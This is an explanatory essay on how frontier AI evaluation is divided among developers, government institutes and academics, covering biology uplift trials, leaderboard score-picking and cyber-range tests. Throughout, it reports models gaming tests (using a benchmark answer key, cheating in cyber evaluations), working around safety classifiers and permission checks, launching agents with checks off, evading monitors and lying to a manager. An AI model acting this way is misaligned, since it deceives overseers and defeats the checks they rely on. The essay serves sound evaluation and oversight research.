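# Who should evaluate frontier AI: the division of work among developers, government institutes and academic researchers

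## What are the two kinds of evaluation work, and who does them?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. At present, they are mostly large language models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nobody can determine a model's abilities from its code or training data, so developers and a growing number of outsiders test it. The results inform decisions such as whether to release the model and how tightly to guard it.

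An AI evaluation is a test of this sort, but some definitions are broader than others. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, defines an evaluation as any measurement of an AI system's performance or impact, including studies of how people use it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, defines it more narrowly as a set of tasks presented to a model. The broader definition suits safety questions better because whether a capability leads to harm depends on who uses the model, for what, and under which circumstances.

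The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models in Britain, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its early statement, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), describes four main methods. Evaluators can run automated question sets. They can have experts probe a model and try to break its safeguards (red-teaming). They can give the model tools and a goal and see how far it gets as an agent. Or they can run a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only older tools such as internet search.

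### Testing for a decision, and research on the tests

People use these methods for two purposes. Decision-oriented testing informs a specific decision with a deadline, such as whether to release a model or which safeguards to require. Foundational evaluation research examines how well the tests themselves measure what their makers claim, regardless of which model is being tested.

The release calendar sets the deadline for a decision-oriented test, which is for whoever has to make the choice, usually a company's leadership and sometimes a government. Such a test succeeds if the answer arrives in time and a better test would not have changed the choice. Crude methods can therefore be enough. When a model fails easy tasks by a wide margin, for example, nobody needs a precise score. The French institute INESIA bases its advice to evaluators with little time or money on this point. AISI's *International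 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice as first settling which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step.

Foundational research is mainly for other evaluators and can take a year if necessary. It succeeds if its finding about the test holds up when someone repeats the work with other models. A result can still be good even if it arrives after a company has retired the model.

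### One example, done both ways

Suppose a developer worries that a new model could help an untrained person carry out a hazardous laboratory procedure, such as producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

When an evaluation is meant to inform a decision, the developer needs to know before release whether the model crosses a capability threshold. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy in that survey's first edition relied on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that recent releases had crossed new thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under the developers' own rules.

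The quick way to check is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If a model did worse than experts on questions about laboratory work, a developer had some grounds for ruling out that it could seriously help a novice. This reasoning stopped applying in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as an organiser of a later laboratory trial recounted for the non-profit evaluator METR (2026). It is much less clear what a high score implies about a model's ability to help a novice.

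The foundational version tests whether the score predicts what novices achieve with the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the steps for making a virus. They received goals, equipment and safety training, but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

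Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer whose threshold was doubling a novice's chances could not have used these results to rule out that the models had reached it.

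The result surprised people. Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 practised forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents forecast completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, far above the actual rates in both groups.

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between benchmark results and laboratory results. First, experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Second, the participants may not have used the models effectively, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, heavier users did no better at growing cells than light users, which is evidence against the second explanation.

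Unlike the laboratory trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, and found that access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The advantage disappeared on one benchmark, and the researchers suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. The two studies used different tasks, so hands-on skill may not explain the whole difference between their results. Still, a developer who had run only the computer-based study would have been far more alarmed than one who had run only the laboratory trial.

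A single trial gives only one comparison between scores and results, so someone has to repeat it as models improve to learn whether a higher score means a model gives more help. The organiser writing for METR proposes perhaps two trials a year, to check the quick benchmarks that developers would keep using for each release. The trial cost $1.9 million, within the range of what leading biology benchmarks cost to build, and the organiser considers skilled staff scarcer than money. The proposal works only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release if a trial turns out badly.

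### Validity, reliability, elicitation and access

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation and use of an evaluation result. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, then found and used the answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a failure of construct validity, because the score no longer reflected the ability the benchmark was designed to measure. The novice trial is relevant to external validity, which is whether test results carry over to real conditions.

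A test is reliable if a second run or a second marker would give the same score. A model's answers vary from run to run even when evaluators set the randomness to zero, so NAAIMES recommends several trials per question. A reliable test can still be invalid. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an airline-booking benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. An idle agent may well get the same undeserved score on a second run, whoever marks it.

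Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the usual limits on computation changed how capable AI agents appeared and how fast frontier AI seemed to be advancing. Evaluators can also overstate a model's ability by tuning their prompts on the same questions that produce the final score.

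Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they see only its inputs and outputs, as the novices in the laboratory did. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities, which can show that the model nearly gave a different answer. White-box access exposes all the model's internals and allows further training. Anthropic used it to look for internal signs that a model had recognised a test. According to figures cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found these signs in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations. A black-box evaluator would have caught only the cases where the model's output mentioned a possible test.

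A helpful-only model is a version trained to follow requests without the usual refusals. Evaluators want one because a refusal looks like a failure in the scores, even though a model that declines to explain a dangerous procedure may be able to explain it. In the novice trial, the developers' safety classifiers, which are separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, were off, but a model may still refuse without them.

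### Who does the work

Developers hold the models and make the release decisions, so most decision-oriented testing starts with them. They also do foundational research. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind surveyed the safety evaluations that existed in 2023 and proposed a framework that adds two layers to capability tests, one for how people interact with a system and one for its effects on society. Anthropic's report on BrowseComp was also foundational work, though awkward for a company to publish because it showed how the company's own model could get around a test.

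Government institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI. The best known are UK AISI, set up in November 2023, and its American counterpart, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and CAISSI since. UK AISI tests models before release, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on companies' goodwill for access. Its founding functions included testing models and foundational safety research, and it did both in 2026. It tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and released a tool that stops an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough. In July it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes the American centre's draft guidance on running automated benchmarks.

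Academic researchers work in universities and usually have no frontier model of their own and no release to approve. Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford, for example, contributed the "evaluation differential", defined as ED = P<sub>T</sub> − P<sub>D</sub>, where P<sub>T</sub> is how often a model shows some behaviour in test-like settings and P<sub>D</sub> is how often it does so in settings that resemble ordinary use. In their illustration, a model deceives its overseers in 5% of tests and the safety limit is 10%, so it seems to pass. If other evidence puts ED at −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 5 + 20 = 25%, far over the limit.

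They also prove that an average score cannot reveal the problem. If tests and use are weighted equally, a model that shows a behaviour always in tests and never in use scores one half, the same as a model that shows it half the time in both. The proof needed no access to any model, and they apply the framework to cases from publicly recorded incidents.

Academics also do decision-oriented work, often by joining another organization's effort. In 2024 UK AISI put Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, in charge of its work on societal impacts before its next round of model tests.

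METR and Apollo Research are non-governmental organisations outside all three groups that specialise in testing models or reviewing developers' evidence. Like a government institute, they depend on developers for access to unreleased models, but they lack state backing and have no standing right to the classified knowledge that a government can use in tests of weapons risks. They publish research much as academics do, but testing is their main work. Both supplied demonstrations for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. In Apollo's, a model managing a simulated share portfolio acted on an insider tip 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager about doing so.

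Organizations outside universities also do foundational work. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the novice trial. Its senior authors included a METR researcher, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. None of the authors listed a university affiliation.

### Can an outside test certify a model as safe?

UK AISI has said that it cannot certify AI systems as safe. In February 2024, the institute wrote that its goal was not to designate any system as "safe" and that it was not responsible for companies' release decisions. In October 2024, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explained that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

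The institute does not appear to have repeated or withdrawn that sentence since, and its later statements are consistent with it. In December 2025 the UK government said that the institute's report on AI trends described results from controlled tests and was not an assessment of real-world risks. In February 2026 AISI wrote that evaluators had yet to settle on best practice for testing whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) spoke of helping to establish practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI would be unlikely to describe the standards as still to come if it thought certification was ready, so its 2024 view most likely stands.

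People still act on evaluation results. AISI wrote in November 2024 that evaluations give governments an empirical basis to decide "if, when and how to intervene", and according to a UK government factsheet, the institute's findings have helped companies make deployment decisions. A test doesn't have to be as rigorous to inform a decision as to certify a product, but for either purpose it has to measure what it is supposed to measure.

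Release schedules don't leave time to wait for better science. According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment. The novice trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. In 2024, UK AISI dealt with this by starting with quick automated tests and moving to slower, more thorough ones where the first results looked worrying. Under this approach, if a quick test misses a danger, nobody has a reason to start the slow one. AISI wrote that it was an open scientific question whether the quick tests could stand in for the slow ones.

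## What can developers test that others cannot, and how far can their results be trusted?

Developers have the most evidence about a frontier model and the strongest interest in what people conclude from that evidence. They can test the model throughout training and use it inside the company before release, while outsiders usually get access only when it is finished or nearly finished.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, give an idea of how useful this early access is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to anyone and blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house.

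### What developers can see before release

A developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, at various points in training. It can test these to find out when a behaviour first appeared, and so which stage of training may have caused it. Someone with only the finished model can observe the behaviour but has to guess where it came from.

The developer also has the training data and a record of what the model did during training. A model that saw a benchmark's answers in training will score too high, and searching the data is the most direct way to check for this. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reviewed the training record for lying, reward hacking (earning a good grade without doing the task as intended), and signs that the model was thinking about its grader.

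Developers can make a helpful-only version of a model whenever they need one. Anthropic tested how well the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, and it scored in the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its scale for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. These criticisms are fair, but Anthropic had chosen the test itself and was about to release the model.

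A company with products on the market can build tests from its usage logs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on a set of difficult conversations modelled on real use. An outsider can invent difficult conversations but cannot know which ones go wrong for the public.

Developers can also run very large tests. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Large tests matter when the behaviour is rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of catching it, while a test of 54,000 should catch it about five times.

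### Internal use, which outsiders cannot see

The biggest difference in access may be that developers use their models internally before anyone outside sees them. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities required safeguards even for internal use of Astra, because of the model's hacking skills and its ability to act on its own. According to OpenAI, Astra models had to pass alignment evaluations and complete a restricted trial before staff could use them widely as coding agents. The company also paused internal work that did not yet comply with the safeguards, so some of that work must have started without them.

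Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model launched other agents with the permission checks switched off. These behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

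Outsiders cannot check either half of that finding. A tiny percentage can still be many cases (0.01% of 10 million outputs is 1,000), and the figure includes only what the monitoring caught. Both companies have doubts about how much their monitoring catches. When OpenAI asked Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

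Internal use also means that "pre-deployment" testing by outsiders may come after the first real deployment. If an evaluator gets a model two weeks before public release, the company's engineers may already be relying on it. The model could therefore sabotage research or break into another system before any outsider has tested it.

Companies publish some information about this period, but most of it comes out at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has a section on internal deployment, as the Astra card did. OpenAI gave an update on Astra's hacking abilities before release but left the details of its safety testing for the system card.

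### What developers leave out of their reports

Good evidence is of little use to others if the developer keeps it private. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders publish on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

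The study covered 186 reports that developers had issued with new models, found by searching company websites for technical reports, system cards, blogs and press releases. It also covered 248 sources published after release, mostly papers and leaderboards by third parties. Each source received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject: 0 if it left the subject out, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for an evaluation with enough detail for a reader to understand it.

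Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64, and developers scored lower on all seven subjects. The way the researchers gathered their sources explains some of this gap. They found third-party papers by searching for each subject, so a paper found in the search for bias had studied bias. They included developers' reports because a model had been released, and gave a report zero for every subject it didn't mention. They also kept only peer-reviewed third-party papers, which removed much of the weaker work.

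Reuel and colleagues establish that developers publish little about the social effects of their models. They do not show that outsiders test better than developers, because their scores measure how much a report discloses, and a badly designed test could still earn a 3. They also left out joint evaluations with UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, which cover other subjects such as biosecurity.

Some of the gaps in reporting are new. Meta published detailed bias evaluations for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but only vague remarks for its latest release in the study. Reporting on environmental impact fell from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. These are small groups of models (four and eleven) from different companies, but the decline also appeared across successive models from the same developer, so developers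 evidently stopped reporting information they knew how to provide.

Ten interviews with people at for-profit and non-profit developers help explain why. One interviewee said the environment had become a "touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that companies often ran evaluations only if they helped sell the product, affected business metrics or were legally required. By contrast, interviewees described intensive testing for sensitive content, where a failure can embarrass the company. Ten people can't represent the industry, but the scores fit their account, since sensitive content was the most consistently reported subject.

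Some gaps aren't strategic, because interviewees also complained that nobody had good methods for measuring some of these effects. Reuel and colleagues think this is why privacy gets so little coverage. Outsiders can fill some gaps and have largely done so for bias. They can't report much on working conditions, which only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned, because only the developer knows whom it hired to label data and what it paid them.

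### Tests with and without safeguards

Gaps in reporting matter more when the missing result would change what a published result means. This can happen with tests for dangerous capabilities, which a developer can run before adding safeguards, afterwards or both. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for publishing both. Tests run before safeguards are added estimate what a criminal could get from the model if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model, while tests run afterwards estimate what a criminal could get from the product as sold.

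To show the difference between what a model knows and what it will help with, researchers tested four models on chemistry that could be useful for weapons. They had no helpful-only versions, which are trained not to refuse requests, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions, which the models almost never refused. They then turned the questions into open-ended requests and kept 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both reached 70–75% accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, so a knowledge test alone would have made them look equally dangerous. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, and o1 with 10–15%.

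A refusal test alone would also have been misleading, because models that comply at similar rates can differ widely in knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but showed less knowledge, with 55% and 45% accuracy, so a successful attack on their safeguards would have given the attacker less. The compliance rates are rough because they come from only 39 requests.

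Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in March 2025 and found that OpenAI's system card for o1 compared results from before and after safeguards were added in detail. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version for its weapons tests and published no results from after safeguards were added. For Gemini 1.5, Google published only results from after they were added. On chemical, biological and nuclear risks, Meta wrote one sentence saying it had not detected meaningful help to malicious users, and did not state which version it had tested. The report on DeepSeek-V3 contained no safety evaluation.

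Anthropic has since filled much of its own gap. The September 2026 card covers both what the model can do and how often it refuses harmful requests. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators versions with and without refusal training. However, it chooses which version to test depending on the context, so readers won't always find both results for the same test.

The labels can also be misleading. Anthropic at one point describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but reports that it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It is therefore not a pre-mitigation model as Bowen and colleagues use the term, although the helpful-only version is.

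OpenAI likewise ran many of Astra's safety tests without the filters it uses in its products, but the model had already learned to refuse. For conversations about self-harm and violence, it also tested Astra with one of the extra safeguards switched on, which helps show what that safeguard adds.

### Picking the best score

Developers can also mislead people with accurate numbers by running a test many times and reporting only the best result. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models by having users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

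*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that companies could enter several unreleased variants under false names and never publish most of the scores. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested 10. The study found no private variants from academic laboratories.

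Choosing the best of several variants raises the expected score even if the variants are equally good, because each rating contains some luck. If ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points above their true level. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

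LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that picks its highest score benefits from that noise. LMArena also said that all providers could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to find a company's best model. If one variant is better than the rest, some of the gain from picking the highest scorer is real.

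LMArena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as new users voted. Singh and colleagues relied partly on a simulation, and its result depends on how different they assumed the variants would be. They also report that result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

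Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought LMArena's first reply didn't address the main problem, which was that companies could still enter dozens of models and hide all the scores but one, giving them a reason to game the leaderboard. LMArena later promised to mark a rating as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than 10 variants at once.

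The critics had an interest too, since several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of these models seemed to appear less often than its competitors. They disclosed this, and LMArena did not deny that private testing took place. The selective publication is therefore well established, but the size of the distortion is still disputed and may be small once enough people have voted.

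Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, and the study contains no evidence that companies also publish safety test results selectively. But a developer who runs a safety test on several checkpoints and publishes only one result could produce the same bias, and outsiders would have no record of the other runs.

### Better tests, and tests of each other's models

Developers also do research that makes it easier to check their work. Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models. University groups can use it on any model they can access, including Anthropic's. Anthropic also studied whether models could reason about a malicious task without getting caught, and found that the models of the time could not when both their reasoning and their outputs were monitored. OpenAI's later results with Astra are a reason to repeat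 such studies with each generation of models.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other. OpenAI used the public interface to Anthropic's models, so it had far less access to them than Anthropic has.

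The Claude models did very well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly better than o3. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals. In one scenario, though, the gap with o3 disappeared once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. On questions meant to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more false statements.

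When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it found o3 the most robust, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that the science of alignment evaluations is "new and far from mature".

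A competitor has no obvious reason to hide a model's faults, so it is informative that OpenAI said Anthropic's results broadly matched what OpenAI already knew. OpenAI also learned from the exercise, because Anthropic tested for odd behaviour in situations that OpenAI had not prioritised. An outsider can be useful simply by having different ideas about what might go wrong.

The exercise also showed that test prompts can favor one model over another even when the developer is honest. OpenAI's staff had written some of the prompts by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so these prompts could make Claude look good while missing weaknesses that only Claude had. A developer's comparisons between its old and new models can go wrong in a similar way. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted a set of jailbreaks better than earlier models, but notes that the attacks were designed to beat those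 earlier models. To check whether Astra's training had prepared it for unfamiliar attacks, the company took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training.

### Does the conflict of interest bias the results?

Developers' results are open to doubt because a company that spends heavily on a model wants to release it, and its own employees test it. They choose the tests, decide when to stop looking for problems, interpret unclear scores and control what the company publishes. Any of these choices could bias the results even if no one falsifies data.

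There is good evidence that developers are selective about what they publish. They have stopped reporting on subjects that became awkward, and some have tested many variants but made only one score public. This behaviour suggests that the safety results they do publish may be too favourable. Showing this directly would require a developer and an independent team to run the same test on the same version of a model, having agreed in advance to publish whatever they found. The 2025 exchange came closest, but the two companies ran different tests, and each had less access to the other's model than its owner did.

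The available comparisons don't show a large bias in developers' results. Anthropic writes that METR's findings from testing Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's own view that the risk from automated AI research was low. This is modest reassurance, since Anthropic decided what METR could see. An outside evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it and who can stop it from publishing.

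Companies also publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and later corrected some of the card's health benchmark scores after finding a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to access. These admissions are evidence against wholesale concealment, but they can't show what a company chose to omit, and Anthropic itself rated the partner's discovery as low severity.

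Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping the main role in testing. They know how their models work and where earlier versions failed, and OpenAI cited familiarity with its own models as one reason it was hard to compare them fairly with Anthropic's. An evaluator who is bad at eliciting a model's capabilities may declare it safe because it failed a task that its developer could have got it to complete. Security is another reason to keep some work inside the company, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that creating extra helpful-only versions of a model adds to the risk of theft.

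Developers can also argue that they have reason to find problems before the public does, because a dangerous or embarrassing product can lose them customers and bring lawsuits. This seems right for harms that people can trace to the product, and it would help explain the heavy testing for sensitive content. The argument is weaker when the harm falls mostly on others. If a company's model helped someone cause an epidemic, the company would suffer only a small part of the harm. It also has little to lose from poor working conditions at a data-labelling contractor if nobody outside can find out about them.

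## What can government institutes do, and what limits them?

Government institutes have no model to sell, so they lack a developer's main reason to play down a bad result. They can also draw on intelligence agencies, run the same test on rival companies' models and take the findings straight to ministers. But they depend on developers for access to models, and on politicians for money and permission to publish. In 2026 US officials told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments, and the British institute reportedly did not get early access to several new American models.

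### What a public body can add

Classified knowledge matters most in tests for weapons risks. An outsider testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon has to guess which steps are hardest, and can't publish good questions about those steps without informing people who might misuse them. Officials with security clearance may know where real weapons programmes stalled, and can judge whether a model's answer would have helped.

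UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The American centre has a narrower remit. It leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

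Institutes can also compare models from different developers. A system card mostly compares a new model with the same company's older ones, under conditions the company chose. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, and step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

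Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers called the assessment preliminary because their hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and because the model's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark. They published on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers. Once weights are public, nobody can recall the model or keep its safeguards switched on, so a rough assessment before the release was more useful than a precise one in the autumn.

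Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has direct access to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The government also has its own use for AISI's results. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes officials trying out frontier models to defend public-sector networks and cites AISI's evaluations of what those models can do.

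Developers act on some of the findings before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI's pre-deployment tests identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Transformer found several of AISI's discoveries in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but none from the American centre. The American centre may have made discoveries that the cards leave out, since developers choose what to include.

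However, being inside government doesn't guarantee influence over its decisions. In mid-2026 the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. The American centre appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

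### The hacking test of December 2026

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In earlier ranges, including The Last Ones, AISI planted a weak route for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing this range. SpecterOps, a security company, helped build it, and NCSC reviewed the design.

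GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, where the median was 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

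Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence, but they don't establish the success rate very precisely. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still get 12 in a row about one time in 20. GPT-6 Astra's record is a little less certain because it excludes runs that didn't finish.

Three features of the test made it easier than a real attack on a company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as it usually does when measuring ability. The network had no security team watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks. Until it reports on one, nobody can tell from these tests how the models would do against defenders who notice and react.

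The test was still useful for a decision. OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability under its own policy, and AISI said its results supported the rating. Readers of OpenAI's system card therefore had an outside assessment as well as the company's own.

Zero Energy was less useful as a lasting measure. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Henry de Zoete, chief executive of the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote when the results came out. Two models beat the range every time, so differences between them, and any further improvement, can show up only in time and cost. The Last Ones also became less useful as models improved. In April 2026 only one model had ever completed it, but by July a model with public weights had done so. AISI expects to test other companies' models, but its Zero Energy results so far cover only OpenAI's, so they don't yet compare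 developers.

### Work that other evaluators can use

AISI also does foundational research and releases much of it for free. Its main testing software, Inspect, is free and open-source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. Shared software makes results easier to check. If a university group and a government institute write a test in the same framework, each can run the other's version without rebuilding it, and a difference in scores is less likely to come from the underlying software.

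The institute serves the same purpose by studying how computing limits change scores, surveying good practice, and comparing models from different companies over time. AISI tracks how many steps of The Last Ones successive models complete, and publishes the results along with the ways its cyber ranges fall short of real networks.

AISI also funds outside research. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000 per project. The maximum grant could pay for a good deal of work on benchmarks, but only about a seventh of the cost of the laboratory trial of novices. Academics who wanted to repeat that trial would need several such grants or another funder.

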